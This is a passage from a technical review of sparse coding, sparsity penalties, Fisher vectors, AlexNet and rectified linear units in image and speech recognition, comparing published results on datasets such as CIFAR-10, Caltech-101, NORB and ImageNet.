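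Rigamonti and colleagues tested sparse encoding more directly and found no benefit. With the same filters, they computed features either by plain convolution, which slides each filter over the image, or by solving for a sparse code. They rectified and pooled both kinds of features in the same way before classifying them. Plain convolution did at least as well on CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101 with every filter set they tried, and accuracy dropped sharply as the codes became sparser.

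Rigamonti and colleagues compared sparse codes with convolution on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. With very weak random noise, convolution reached 69.4% accuracy, while sparse codes reached 67.1% with 58% of their coefficients active and 54.4% with 11% active. Sparse codes helped only when the random noise was strong. The best one, with 69% of its coefficients active, then reached 63.5%, against 60.3% for convolution. Sparse codes did not help when the researchers drew random lines over the images. The researchers thought this was because the codes were mostly reproducing the lines.

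They also computed the sparse code in two ways, by gradient descent on the L1-penalized loss and by a greedy method called matching pursuit. At the same level of sparsity, the two methods reconstructed images about equally well, but classification was much worse with the features from matching pursuit. A code that reconstructs an image accurately with few patterns is therefore not necessarily good for recognition. In all their experiments, pooling made the features dense again, so the classifier never received a sparse input.

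The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The best nonlinearity in Rigamonti and colleagues' experiments separated positive from negative filter responses, which Coates and Ng's soft threshold also does when α is zero. With random patches, Coates and Ng gained only 0.6 points by replacing the α = 0 encoder with sparse coding. They gained more from a positive threshold, which Rigamonti and colleagues did not try.

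Redundant patterns may also explain part of the difference. Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues (2014) again found that sparsity did not improve classification with convolutional features, except when they artificially introduced redundancy. Coates and Ng had 1,600 patterns for patches of only 108 numbers, so many of their patterns must have overlapped.

### A sparsity penalty in supervised training

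In the experiments of Coates and Ng and of Rigamonti and colleagues, the encoder never learned from labels. Rigamonti and colleagues therefore concluded only that sparsity brought no advantage, at least when it was not tailored to the classification task. Jarrett and colleagues tested encoders trained with labels in their later paper, which they wrote in November 2011 but did not post until 2016.

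They trained two-layer convolutional networks from random weights using only labels, and then added an L1 penalty on the layers' pooled outputs to the label loss. They compared both versions with networks pretrained with predictive sparse decomposition, which learns a dictionary by sparse coding and trains a fast encoder to predict the sparse codes. All the networks below used the same simple encoder, with S-shaped tanh units followed by rectification.

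| Training | Caltech-101 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 65.4% | 70.0% |
| Labels and L1 penalty | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Sparse pretraining, then labels | 66.2% | 74.7% |

The L1 penalty raised accuracy by more than 3 points on both Caltech-101 and CIFAR-10. Pretraining added only 0.8 points on Caltech-101, less than the variation between random splits of the data, but it added more than the penalty did on CIFAR-10. The best networks used a more complex encoder and pretraining that also used the labels, and they reached 70.6% accuracy on Caltech-101 and 77.6% on CIFAR-10.

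Jarrett and colleagues concluded that supervised training with a sparsity penalty was almost as good as complex pretraining and much simpler. Their result is the clearest evidence from the period that an explicit sparsity objective could raise accuracy without pretraining, and it counts against the view that sparsity penalties disappeared because they never worked.

The researchers did not compare the L1 penalty with another regularizer of similar strength, so the gain may have come from restricting the network in general rather than from sparsity. With the more complex encoder, the penalty added only 1 point on Caltech-101, which they attributed to difficulty training that encoder from random weights. Because the paper stayed unpublished, few people outside the group can have considered it when they chose their methods in 2012.

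### Sparsity when labels are scarce

Coates and Ng found that sparse coding had a real advantage over the soft threshold when they had few labels. On Caltech-101, with 30 training images per class and image descriptors called SIFT in place of raw pixels, the gap was large:

| Dictionary | Sparse coding encoder | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 67.2% | 66.6% |
| Random descriptors | 72.6% | 64.3% |
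| Sparse coding | 72.6% | 67.7% |
| OMP, one pattern | 71.9% | 63.2% |

Caltech-101 differs from CIFAR-10 in more than the number of labels, so Coates and Ng also varied the number of labels on CIFAR-10. The encoders performed about equally well with large labeled sets, but sparse coding did much better with small ones. On STL-10, sparse coding reached 59.0% accuracy, compared with 54.9% for the soft threshold. Coates and Ng argued that regularization and prior knowledge matter more when a classifier has few labels to learn from.

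Part of the gap on Caltech-101 came from the fixed threshold. When Coates and Ng adjusted the threshold for each input so that exactly 20 features were active, accuracy with the sparse coding dictionary rose from 67.7% to 70.1%, which closed about half of the gap. Competition between patterns may explain the rest.

Two results do not fit the explanation that sparse codes helped mainly when labeled images were scarce. Rigamonti and colleagues used only 15 or 30 training images per class on Caltech-101, and plain convolution did at least as well as sparse coding. Their filters worked on grayscale pixels and their accuracies stayed below 55%, so their features may have been too weak to show an advantage that appeared with SIFT. In Jarrett and colleagues' networks, the L1 penalty added 3.6 points with 30 labels per class and 3.1 points with 5,000 per class on CIFAR-10. If the explanation were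 right, the gain on CIFAR-10 should have been much smaller.

Sparse training on unlabeled images, as opposed to sparse encoding, also helped little when labels were scarce, the situation that had motivated unsupervised learning. On Caltech-101, a dictionary of random descriptors did as well as one learned by sparse coding when the encoder was sparse coding, and pretraining added only about a percentage point in both of the Jarrett group's comparisons.

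### Shallow networks, small images and few labels

All of these systems had one or two layers of learned features, so they could not show whether sparsity matters more or less in deeper networks. In *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, Coates and Ng extended simple unsupervised training to several layers and reached 82.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 60.1% on STL-10, only slightly higher than the 81.5% and 59.0% from their single-layer systems. These results do not separate the effect of sparsity from that of depth.

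These tests also used small images. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, and Coates and Ng shrank the STL-10 images to the same size. Rigamonti and colleagues explored their many settings on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, because larger ones took too long to process, and checked only the best combinations at full size. In images this small, a dictionary patch 6 pixels wide covers a good part of an object. Coates, Lee and Ng found that patches 12 pixels wide did no better with the same number of patterns. Larger photographs may need patterns that a random sample of patches would miss.

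Even the tests considered to have plentiful labels had few by the standards of the ImageNet competition. CIFAR-10 had 50,000 labeled training images, and the harder version of NORB had 58,320. In most of the tests, researchers also trained only a classifier on fixed features, so they measured whether sparse codes made good inputs for a separate classifier. The exception was Jarrett and colleagues' test of an L1 penalty, which they tried only with two layers of features.

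## From sparse coding to AlexNet in the ImageNet competition

The ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, gave every team about 1.2 million labeled training photographs in 1,000 categories, 24 times as many labels as CIFAR-10. In the first year, 11 teams made 35 submissions (Berg, Li and Deng, 2010, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*). Teams could make five guesses per image, because a photograph may show several objects but has only one official label. The main score was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among the five guesses. The top-1 error counts only the best guess.

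The type of system that won changed twice in three years. The best results on the 2010 test images, the only ones with public labels, were:

| System | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| NEC-UIUC, winner of the 2010 contest | 47.1% | 28.2% |
| Fisher vectors (2011) | 45.7% | 25.7% |
| AlexNet (2012) | 37.5% | 17.0% |

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, compares AlexNet with the winner of the 2010 competition, which it describes as an average of six sparse-coding models trained on different features. That description is only partly accurate, because the winning team had already moved away from the standard L1 penalty.

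### The 2010 winner

The winning team came mainly from the company NEC and the University of Illinois. Lin, Lv and colleagues, in *Large-scale Image Classification*, describe a system with the same basic structure as those in the earlier tests:

1. Shrink the photograph to at most 500 pixels on each side and take closely spaced patches 16, 24 and 32 pixels wide. Summarize each patch with hand-designed descriptors. One type, HOG, records the strength of edges in each direction and mostly captures shape. Another, LBP, captures texture.
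2. Encode each descriptor as a much longer list of numbers, using a codebook of patterns that K-means has learned without labels.
3. Pool the codes over the whole image and over several parts of it, then join the results. With 8,192 patterns and ten regions, this gives 81,920 numbers per photograph.
4. Train 1,000 linear support vector machines, one per category, to separate that category from all the others.

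The team did this for six combinations of descriptor, coding method and codebook size, then summed the classifiers' scores with a weight for each combination. The system used labels only to train the classifiers and set these weights. Every earlier step was designed by hand or learned without labels.

### Local coordinate coding

For half of the six feature sets, the team used local coordinate coding. In their contest slides, Lin, Lv and colleagues, *ImageNet classification*, set its loss beside the sparse coding loss. Both contain the same reconstruction error, but in place of the L1 penalty, local coordinate coding has

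λ Σᵢ ‖x − dᵢ‖² |zᵢ|

where x is the descriptor, dᵢ is the i-th pattern in the codebook and zᵢ is that pattern's coefficient. The L1 penalty charges the same price for every pattern. Local coordinate coding multiplies the price by the squared distance between the pattern and the descriptor, so distant patterns become expensive. Suppose the descriptor is (2, 1) and the codebook contains (4, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2). The patterns can differ in length here because the codebook stays fixed during encoding. Two codes rebuild the descriptor perfectly:

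| Code | L1 penalty | Distance-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × (4, 2) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.5 × (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The L1 penalty is lower for the code with one distant pattern, but the distance-weighted penalty is lower for the code with two nearby patterns, even though that code is less sparse.

This choice was made because of the linear classifier, which gives each pattern a weight and scores a descriptor by summing the weights multiplied by the coefficients. Suppose the ideal score for a category is a curved function of the descriptor. If each pattern's weight equals the ideal score at that pattern, the classifier interpolates between those scores. In the example, the nearby code gives (2, 1) the average of the scores for (2, 0) and (2, 2), which is probably close to right. The distant code gives it half the score for (4, 2), which could be far off. Lin and colleagues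 show that the interpolation error is at most the sum of a reconstruction term and a distance term, which correspond to the two parts of the loss.

In practice the team used a shortcut from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2010), *Locality-Constrained Linear Coding for Image Classification*, instead of minimizing this loss. It finds the patterns nearest to the descriptor, typically 20 in the NEC-UIUC system, and sets the coefficients of all other patterns to zero. It then fits the remaining coefficients by least squares, constrained to add up to 1. This fit has an exact formula, so encoding is much faster than solving an L1 problem.

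With 8,192 patterns, at most about 0.24% of the coefficients are nonzero. For that reason, Lin and colleagues called the method a form of sparse coding, and they noted that its features stayed sparse even after pooling. But the rule selects patterns because they are close to the descriptor, and the sparsity results from that selection. They also wrote that the method often classified images at least as well as traditional sparse coding, though they did not include a side-by-side test.

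The other three feature sets used super-vector coding, which finds the single pattern nearest to a descriptor and records the difference between the two, along with a small constant. The code for each patch is mostly zeros, but different patches have nonzero values in different positions, and the pooled features were dense enough that the team did not store them in a sparse format.

In ImageNet's official results, the team's best entry, which combined its two coding methods, had a top-5 error of 28.2%, against 34.6% for its entry with only one of them. The runner-up, a team from Xerox's European research center (XRCE), had 33.6% with a Fisher vector system. The winning margin over Fisher vectors therefore came from combining the two coding methods, since neither sparse codes nor super-vectors alone had been shown to beat Fisher vectors.

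### Fisher vectors

Fisher vectors were the main alternative to sparse codes for large photograph collections. They extend the bag of visual words, which counts how many of an image's patches fall into each of a fixed set of clusters. A Fisher vector also records how the patches in each cluster differ from what is typical for that cluster.

The clusters are bell-shaped distributions (Gaussians) fitted to descriptors from many images, and each has a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the descriptor. Suppose one of those numbers has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in some cluster, and a photograph has four patches there with values 7, 7, 9 and 5. In units of standard deviation, they differ from the mean by 1, 1, 2 and 0. The Fisher vector stores two averages, up to constant factors:

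- the average difference, here 1, which shows that the patches are higher than usual;
- the average of the squared differences minus 1, here 0.5, which shows that they are more spread out around the cluster's mean than usual.

A count would record only that there were four patches. In the full method a patch can also belong partly to several clusters.

Fisher vectors are very long because each cluster contributes so many numbers. Sánchez and Perronnin's *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification* used vectors of up to 524,288 numbers per photograph, with 1,024 clusters, two averages for each of the 64 numbers in a descriptor, and four image regions. The 25.7% top-5 error in the first table came from using two types of descriptor, one for edges and one for color. The edge descriptor alone gave an error of 32.1%.

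Longer Fisher vectors helped more as the training set grew. When Sánchez and Perronnin lengthened the vectors by raising the number of clusters from 16 to 256, top-5 accuracy rose from 97.5% to 98.2% with 10 categories, and from 32.7% to 46.2% with all 1,000. Coates and Ng had found that sparse coding's advantage over a simple threshold disappeared when labels were plentiful. The Fisher vector results suggest that more detailed features, by contrast, became more valuable.

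Fisher vectors are not designed to be sparse, but about half of their entries are zero. In *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues found that accuracy improved when they made the vectors less sparse by replacing the size of each entry with its square root and keeping the sign. Zeros stay at zero, but small values grow relative to large ones, so 0.01 and 1 become 0.1 and 1. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, this step raised average precision (a score out of 100 for how well a system ranks images) from 49.6 to 57.9 with edge descriptors. No other change to the original method helped as much.

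The square root may help because linear classifiers compare images by multiplying matching entries, which works poorly when few entries are large in both images. But Sánchez and colleagues also proposed that it corrects for repetition, since overlapping patches count the same piece of an image several times. Their test supports this second explanation: the gain was 1.8 points when the patches did not overlap and 4.5 when they overlapped by more than 80%. The gain therefore does not by itself show that sparsity was harmful.

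The first table also makes the comparison between sparse codes and Fisher vectors look more direct than it is. Super-vector coding is closely related to Fisher vectors. Both record how patches differ from their cluster's center, though only Fisher vectors also record the spread. Half of the feature sets in NEC-UIUC's winning 2010 system used super-vectors, so that system was partly based on a method similar to Fisher vectors.

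Fisher vectors had nevertheless become the standard method before AlexNet. The XRCE team won the 2011 classification contest with a compressed version of them, according to ImageNet (2011). In 2012, all five of AlexNet's rivals in the classification task used Fisher vectors or an extension of them, and none of the team descriptions in ImageNet (2012) mentions sparse coding. The three best of these rivals had top-5 errors between 26.2% and 27.1%. The L1 penalty had therefore disappeared from the leading systems before AlexNet replaced Fisher vectors at the top of the contest.

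### AlexNet

AlexNet passes a 224-by-224-pixel color image through eight layers of learned weights. The first five are convolutional. The first has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, applied at every fourth pixel, and the second has 256 filters of 5 by 5. The next three have 384, 384 and 256 filters of 3 by 3. Max pooling follows the first, second and fifth layers. Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units come next, and the last layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. All the hidden units are ReLUs, which Krizhevsky and colleagues chose because they train several times faster than S-shaped units. The network has about 650,000 units and 60 million weights, and the team split it across two graphics processors because it did not fit on one.

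Training maximized the probability of the correct label, and the loss had no term for sparse activations. The team used dropout and data augmentation to reduce overfitting, along with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. In most hidden layers they set the initial biases to 1 so that the ReLUs would receive positive inputs and learn faster, which worked against sparsity at the start of training. The sparsity penalty of Lee, Ekanadham and Ng had instead lowered biases.

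AlexNet did keep a form of competition between units. After the first two layers, a step called local response normalization divides each unit's output by

(2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

where S is the sum of the squared outputs of up to five neighboring filters at the same position, including the unit's own. A unit with an output of 100 falls to about 44 if its neighbors are off, and to about 23 if four neighbors are also at 100. Unlike the competition in sparse coding, this step only scales outputs down, so it produces no new zeros. It lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points.

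### The team's decision not to pretrain without labels

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they left out unsupervised pretraining "to simplify our experiments", although they expected it to help, especially if computing power allowed much larger networks without a matching increase in labeled data. In their contest slides, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), they described the network as "entirely supervised", with all its filters starting from random noise.

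The team knew the older methods well. Hinton had started layer-by-layer pretraining in 2006, and Krizhevsky had written a 2010 manuscript on convolutional deep belief networks, which use it. Their remark is therefore good evidence that they had not concluded pretraining was useless, and they had no result either way.

They did pretrain some networks with labels. They trained these on the full ImageNet collection of the time, 15 million images in about 22,000 categories, and then fine-tuned them on the contest's 1,000 categories. The top-5 errors in the 2012 contest were:

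| Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| One network, contest images only | 18.2% |
| Five networks averaged, contest images only | 16.4% |
| One network, pretrained on all of ImageNet with labels | 16.6% |
| Seven networks averaged, two of them pretrained with labels | 15.3% |
| Runner-up, Fisher vectors | 26.2% |

The two single-network figures come from the validation images because the test labels were not public. Krizhevsky and colleagues said their validation and test errors differed by no more than 0.1 points.

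The pretrained network was 1.6 points better than the ordinary one, but it also had a sixth convolutional layer, so the gain cannot be credited to pretraining alone. The extra layer may account for much of it. The pretrained network's top-1 error was 1.7 points lower, and the team found that removing a middle layer from the ordinary network raised top-1 error by about 2 points. However, adding a sixth layer may not help as much as removing one hurts, and the team did not publish results for a network with six convolutional layers trained only on the contest images.

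Pretraining was also not what won the contest. A single network trained only on the contest images beat the runner-up by 8 points.

### Limits of the comparison

AlexNet's lead over the 2010 winner, 11.2 points on the same test images, is much larger than any difference between encoders or dictionaries on datasets of that scale. But the two systems differed in nearly every way. The 2010 winner used hand-designed descriptors, a single layer of coding and a linear classifier, and ran on a cluster of CPUs. AlexNet learned all its features from pixels, had eight layers and ran on GPUs.

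AlexNet and the 2010 NEC-UIUC system trained on the same 1.2 million labeled images, so the number of labels does not explain the gap between them. AlexNet also fit fewer weights to those labels. The smallest of the six NEC-UIUC feature sets had 81,920 numbers per photograph, so 1,000 classifiers on those features had about 82 million weights, more than all of AlexNet. The two systems differed in that the labels shaped every layer of AlexNet but left the descriptors and codes in the 2010 system unchanged.

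More labels may still have widened AlexNet's lead. On a larger version of ImageNet, with 10,184 categories and 8.9 million images, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 40.9%, against 60.9% for the best published result. The gap was 20 points, compared with 8.7 points between AlexNet and Fisher vectors on the 2010 test set. This comparison is only suggestive, because the network for the larger dataset again had a sixth convolutional layer and a harder task leaves more room for improvement.

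Krizhevsky and colleagues tested some parts of AlexNet separately. The full network had a top-5 error 1.2 points lower than a smaller version on one GPU, and letting the pooling regions overlap lowered the error by 0.3 points. They did not report results for a version with an L1 penalty on the activations or one that started from sparse pretraining. AlexNet reached record accuracy without either, but their results don't show whether either would have improved it.

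Jarrett and colleagues gained about 3 points from an L1 penalty. The same gain in AlexNet would have been larger than the gain from response normalization, but the penalty might have helped AlexNet much less, because dropout and data augmentation already restrained overfitting. Even a 3-point gain would not have changed the 2012 ranking, because AlexNet already led by several times that margin.

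## Rectified units and sparsity without a penalty

AlexNet's loss had no term encouraging sparse activations, but all its hidden units were ReLUs, which output exact zeros for many inputs. ReLUs made deep networks easier to train from random weights, which reduced the need for pretraining. They also produced sparse activations without a penalty, which reduced the need for an explicit one. There is much less evidence that the zeros themselves improved accuracy.

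### Exact zeros and error signals

A ReLU outputs max(0, x), where x is the sum of the unit's weighted inputs and its bias. If a unit has weights of 0.5 and −0.8, a bias of 0 and two inputs of 1, the sum is −0.3 and the output is exactly 0. A sigmoid unit with the same sum outputs about 0.43. Its output falls to 0.01 at a sum of about −4.6 and never reaches zero.

About half of the units in a new ReLU network output zero for any given input because researchers usually draw the starting weights from a distribution symmetric around zero and set the biases to zero. Reversing the sign of all of a unit's weights reverses the sign of its weighted sum, and both sets of weights are equally likely, so the sum is as likely to be negative as positive.

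ReLUs also help with training. Backpropagation sends an error signal from the output layer back toward the input, and each unit along the way multiplies the signal by its slope. A sigmoid unit's slope is at most 0.25, so the slopes of ten in a row reduce the signal to about a millionth of its size or less. A tanh unit has a slope of 1 when its sum is zero, but only about 0.1 when its output reaches 0.95. An active ReLU has a slope of exactly 1, so the signal passes through any number of active units without shrinking. An inactive ReLU has a slope of 0 and blocks the signal. Glorot and colleagues suggested that this does no harm as long as some units in each layer are active and let the signal through.

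ReLUs removed one cause of fading error signals, but poorly scaled weights along the path can still make them fade. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, calculated that a layer with half of its ReLUs off shrinks the signal by a factor of √2 on average, unless larger weights make up for it. They drew starting weights with a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of connections into a unit. An earlier rule used √(1/n), which ignores the zeros. Over 30 layers, the difference between the rules grows to a factor of about 33,000. A 30-layer ReLU network stalled completely under the earlier rule but trained under the new one, while a 22-layer network trained under both.

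### From Boltzmann machines to ordinary training

ReLUs became popular in deep learning partly as an improvement to pretraining. Jarrett and colleagues had already tried them in convolutional networks. In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Nair and Hinton (2010) used them to give RBMs a more expressive hidden unit. A standard RBM unit is either on or off. They imagined replacing it with infinitely many copies that share the same weights but have lower and lower biases, so that a stronger input switches on more copies. The expected number of active copies is very close to log(1 + eˣ), the softplus function, a smooth curve that resembles a ReLU. For speed, they approximated the number of active copies with a ReLU that has random noise added to its input, and they removed the noise for fine-tuning.

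Nair and Hinton argued for ReLUs mainly because they preserve information about intensity. In a ReLU network with no biases or noise, doubling the brightness of an image doubles every activation and leaves the set of active units unchanged. The RBMs they trained were not especially sparse. On NORB, many units were active for around 20% of the images and another large group for around 60%, whereas Lee and colleagues had aimed for average activations of 2% in their first layer.

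Nair and Hinton tested networks with two hidden layers on the harder, cluttered version of NORB:

| Pretrained layers | ReLU test error | Binary unit test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 23.6% |
| First only | 16.5% | 18.8% |
| Both | 15.2% | 18.8% |

ReLU networks that started from random weights beat binary networks with full pretraining. Pretraining lowered the error of ReLU networks by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points for binary networks.

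Krizhevsky and colleagues chose ReLUs for AlexNet because they sped up training, and measured this effect on CIFAR-10. A four-layer convolutional network with ReLUs reached 25% training error in a sixth as many training steps as the same network with tanh units. They chose each network's learning rate separately to make training as fast as possible, and used no regularization. The size of the effect varied with the architecture.

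AlexNet took five to six days to train on two GPUs, so a sixfold slowdown would have meant about a month per run. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units. But their test measured how quickly a network fits its training images, so it does not show that ReLUs, or their zeros, help on new images.

### Pretraining with rectified units

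Glorot, Bordes and Bengio's 2011 paper was the most direct test of whether ReLU networks still needed pretraining. Its experiments used MNIST, CIFAR-10, the cluttered version of NORB (233,172 training images) and NISTP (about 82 million distorted character images in 62 classes).

Their networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, except on NORB, where they copied Nair and Hinton's two layers of 4,000 and 2,000. They pretrained some networks as stacked denoising autoencoders, with about a quarter of the pixels set to zero, and started others from random weights. They also tried softplus units, which have the same general shape as ReLUs but never output exact zeros. The test errors were:

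| Unit | Pretrained | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NISTP | NORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Yes | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |
| ReLU | No | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |
| Tanh | Yes | 1.16% | 50.79% | 35.89% | 17.66% |
| Tanh | No | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |
| Softplus | Yes | 1.17% | 49.52% | 33.27% | 19.19% |
| Softplus | No | 1.77% | 53.20% | 35.48% | 17.68% |

Pretraining lowered the error of tanh networks on all four datasets, including by 1.63 points on NORB. For ReLU networks, it made almost no difference on NISTP and NORB, the two largest datasets, but it lowered error by 0.23 points on MNIST and 0.90 points on CIFAR-10. Glorot and colleagues' description, "almost no improvement", is therefore fair for the two large datasets but understates the gain on the smaller ones.

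The NORB result conflicts with Nair and Hinton's, because pretraining cut their ReLU network's error from 17.6% to 15.2% on the same task. Glorot and colleagues pointed out that they had pretrained with denoising autoencoders instead of RBMs. Their randomly initialized network also did better than Nair and Hinton's, with an error of 16.4%. The lowest error in either paper still came from a pretrained network, so ReLUs had not made pretraining useless.

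Glorot and colleagues' networks, which were fully connected and had no built-in assumptions about images, did poorly on CIFAR-10. They got about half of the test images wrong, while the best single-layer system of Coates, Lee and Ng got about 20% wrong in the same year. The table is evidence of how much pretraining helped networks of this kind, not of how well they compared with other image classifiers.

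### When labels were scarce

In another NORB experiment, Glorot and colleagues pretrained networks on the whole training set without labels, then fine-tuned them on labeled subsets of increasing size. Pretraining helped tanh networks at every subset size. It helped ReLU networks a great deal when few images had labels, but the gain shrank as labels were added and disappeared once every image had one.

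They found a similar benefit outside image recognition, with restaurant reviews. A network had to predict a reviewer's rating on a five-star scale based on which of the 5,000 most common words appeared in the review. It had 10,000 labeled reviews and 300,000 unlabeled ones. The error below is the root mean squared error in stars, a kind of average distance from the true rating that gives extra weight to large misses.

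| Network | Error | Zeros in hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 0.885 | none to measure |
| ReLU, one hidden layer, pretrained | 0.807 | 28.9% |
| ReLU, three hidden layers, pretrained | 0.746 | 53.9% |
| Tanh, three hidden layers, pretrained | 0.774 | 0% |

Without pretraining, the three-layer ReLU network never got its error below 0.833, worse than a pretrained network with a single hidden layer. Unlabeled reviews outnumbered labeled ones by 30 to 1, and researchers had developed unsupervised pretraining for this kind of setting. In the ImageNet contest, by contrast, all 1.2 million training photographs had labels.

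### How much sparsity networks tolerated

In the image experiments, an average of 83.4% of hidden activations in the trained ReLU networks were exactly zero on MNIST, 72.0% on CIFAR-10, 68.0% on NISTP and 73.8% on NORB. Glorot and colleagues applied their L1 penalty of 0.001 during both pretraining and fine-tuning, so this sparsity cannot be credited to ReLUs alone. The paper does not report the percentage of zeros on each dataset without the penalty.

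In the comparison of pretrained and randomly initialized networks, the ReLU networks that did well without pretraining still had an explicit sparsity penalty in their loss. The experiment therefore shows that researchers with plenty of labels could drop pretraining, but it doesn't show that they could also drop the penalty.

Glorot and colleagues also had a practical reason for the penalty. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, and penalizing activity keeps them from growing until they cause numerical problems. Weight decay, which AlexNet used, can also prevent this by keeping the weights small.

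Glorot and colleagues tested how sparsity affected accuracy by training 200 randomly initialized ReLU networks on MNIST, with L1 coefficients between 0 and 0.01. Networks with 70% to almost 85% of their hidden activations at zero had similar test errors, and errors rose beyond about 85%.

The experiment showed that a network could tolerate losing most of its active units without becoming less accurate, which is useful to anyone who wants sparse activations for another reason, such as reducing computation. But if sparsity had improved accuracy, the error should have fallen as the share of zeros rose from 70% to 85%, and it stayed roughly flat. The test was also limited to MNIST, where errors were already below 2% and a small benefit would be hard to detect. Glorot and colleagues listed four theoretical advantages of sparse representations, but wrote only that sparsity "may explain some of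 the benefit" of ReLUs.

Their softplus comparison gives some support to the idea that exact zeros help. On NORB, they rescaled softplus in steps toward a ReLU, and the error fell steadily from 17.68% to 16.40%. They had worried that hard zeros would block error signals, and this result suggested the opposite. But pretrained softplus networks did slightly better than pretrained ReLU networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

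### Speech recognition

Researchers also tested ReLUs on speech recognition, where pretraining was standard and slow. Tóth's 2013 paper, *Phone Recognition with Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, cited a system that needed 62 hours of pretraining and 17 hours of fine-tuning for a training set with only 24 hours of speech. Tóth tried ReLU networks, without pretraining, on TIMIT, a standard set of recorded sentences in which the system has to identify each speech sound, or phone.

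With one type of input features, Tóth's best network had a phone error rate of 20.8%, against 20.7% for an earlier pretrained network that used the same features and more layers. With another type, it had 21.8%, against 22.3% for a pretrained network. The test set had only 192 sentences, and Tóth warned that results on it might be unreliable, so these comparisons are best read as ties. Matching the pretrained networks was enough to make the long pretraining stage look unnecessary.

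Tóth also compared networks with and without a sparsity penalty, a comparison missing from Glorot and colleagues' main table. The penalty was λ times the sum of log(1 + a²) over the activations a, and he found no significant difference between it and an L1 penalty. The log penalty raised the share of zeros from 64–65% to 72% and lowered the phone error by about 0.5 points in every case except the five-layer network on the small test set, where the gain was insignificant.

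This is a small gain from an explicit sparsity objective in supervised training, in the same direction as the gains of more than 3 points that Jarrett and colleagues got from an L1 penalty on images. The penalty was harmful when applied from the start, so Tóth switched it on only after seven to nine passes through the training data, when the weights were fairly stable. He also had to tune its strength. He did not compare it with other regularizers of similar strength, so the half point may not have come from sparsity itself.

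Maas, Hannun and Ng (2013), in *Rectifier Nonlinearities Improve Neural Network Acoustic Models*, worked with far more data, 300 hours of telephone conversations from a collection called Switchboard. They used no pretraining and no regularization, in order to isolate the effect of the unit. Their networks had 2,048 units per hidden layer. They also tested a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. The word error rates were:

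| Hidden layers | Tanh | ReLU | Leaky ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.7% | 25.7% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 26.4% | 24.4% | 24.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 23.6% | 23.7% |

The older method, which modeled speech sounds with mixtures of Gaussians, had an error of 32.6%. A ReLU network with two hidden layers slightly outperformed a tanh network with four hidden layers and 1.76 times as many weights.

In the last layer of the four-layer ReLU network, the average unit was active for only 11% of inputs, although the loss had no sparsity penalty. The average tanh unit was active, meaning above −0.95, more than six times as often. Activity was also spread more evenly across the ReLU units, so the layer's sparsity did not come from a few busy units and many dead ones. Maas and colleagues thought these properties might help explain the ReLU network's better accuracy, but they did not vary sparsity separately. Their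 networks were also still underfitting, meaning they had not fully learned even the training data, so easier optimization is a more likely explanation for the ReLU's advantage here than better regularization.

Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues, mostly at Google, reached similar results with several hundred hours of recorded speech. In *On Rectified Linear Units for Speech Processing*, they trained ReLU networks with up to 12 hidden layers from random weights. Eight layers gave the lowest word error rate, 10.9%. Sigmoid networks with eight layers got stuck in training and reached only 12.0%. After training, about 80% of the ReLUs output zero on average, although the supervised loss contained no sparsity penalty.

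Zeiler and colleagues then tried sparse pretraining with ReLUs. They trained sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty on unlabeled speech, one layer at a time, and used the learned features as the starting weights of a deep ReLU network. The network had many labels to train on, and pretraining sped up its progress at first, but after a few hours it was no more accurate than a network trained from random weights. Two of the coauthors, Hinton and Ranzato, had helped to establish layer-by-layer pretraining and its sparse version.

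### Why the zeros increase without a penalty

A symmetric random start explains why half of the units are off, but not why the share rises to 80% or 90% in some networks, and it does not rise in every network. Rhu, O'Connor and colleagues (2017), in *Compressing DMA Engine*, trained AlexNet on ImageNet and found that 49.4% of activations were zero overall. The first convolutional layer stayed within 2 percentage points of 50% throughout training, while later layers, especially the fully connected ones, were sparser. In every layer except the first, the number of active units dropped quickly early in training and then partly recovered. Across six image networks, the average share of zeros was 62%.

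The early drop may have a general cause. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, showed mathematically that common losses tend to push active ReLUs down at the start of training. The network's first outputs are random guesses, and an active unit makes them larger without making them more accurate, so lowering its activity lowers the loss on average. A unit in the second layer or above receives only zeros and positive numbers from the ReLUs below, so training turns it down by making its weights more negative. More units' sums then fall below zero, which switches those units off.

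This drift does not depend on the data and appeared even when the researchers trained on random inputs with random targets. In a small language model, it made nearly 90% of activations zero. It was weaker or absent in networks that subtract the average from each unit's sum before the ReLU, a common step called batch normalization. The proof covers only the early phase of training, but most of the drift happens then. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, had already found the same pattern in transformers, the type of network used in most current language models. Activations became sparse in models trained on text and on images, even when the labels were random.

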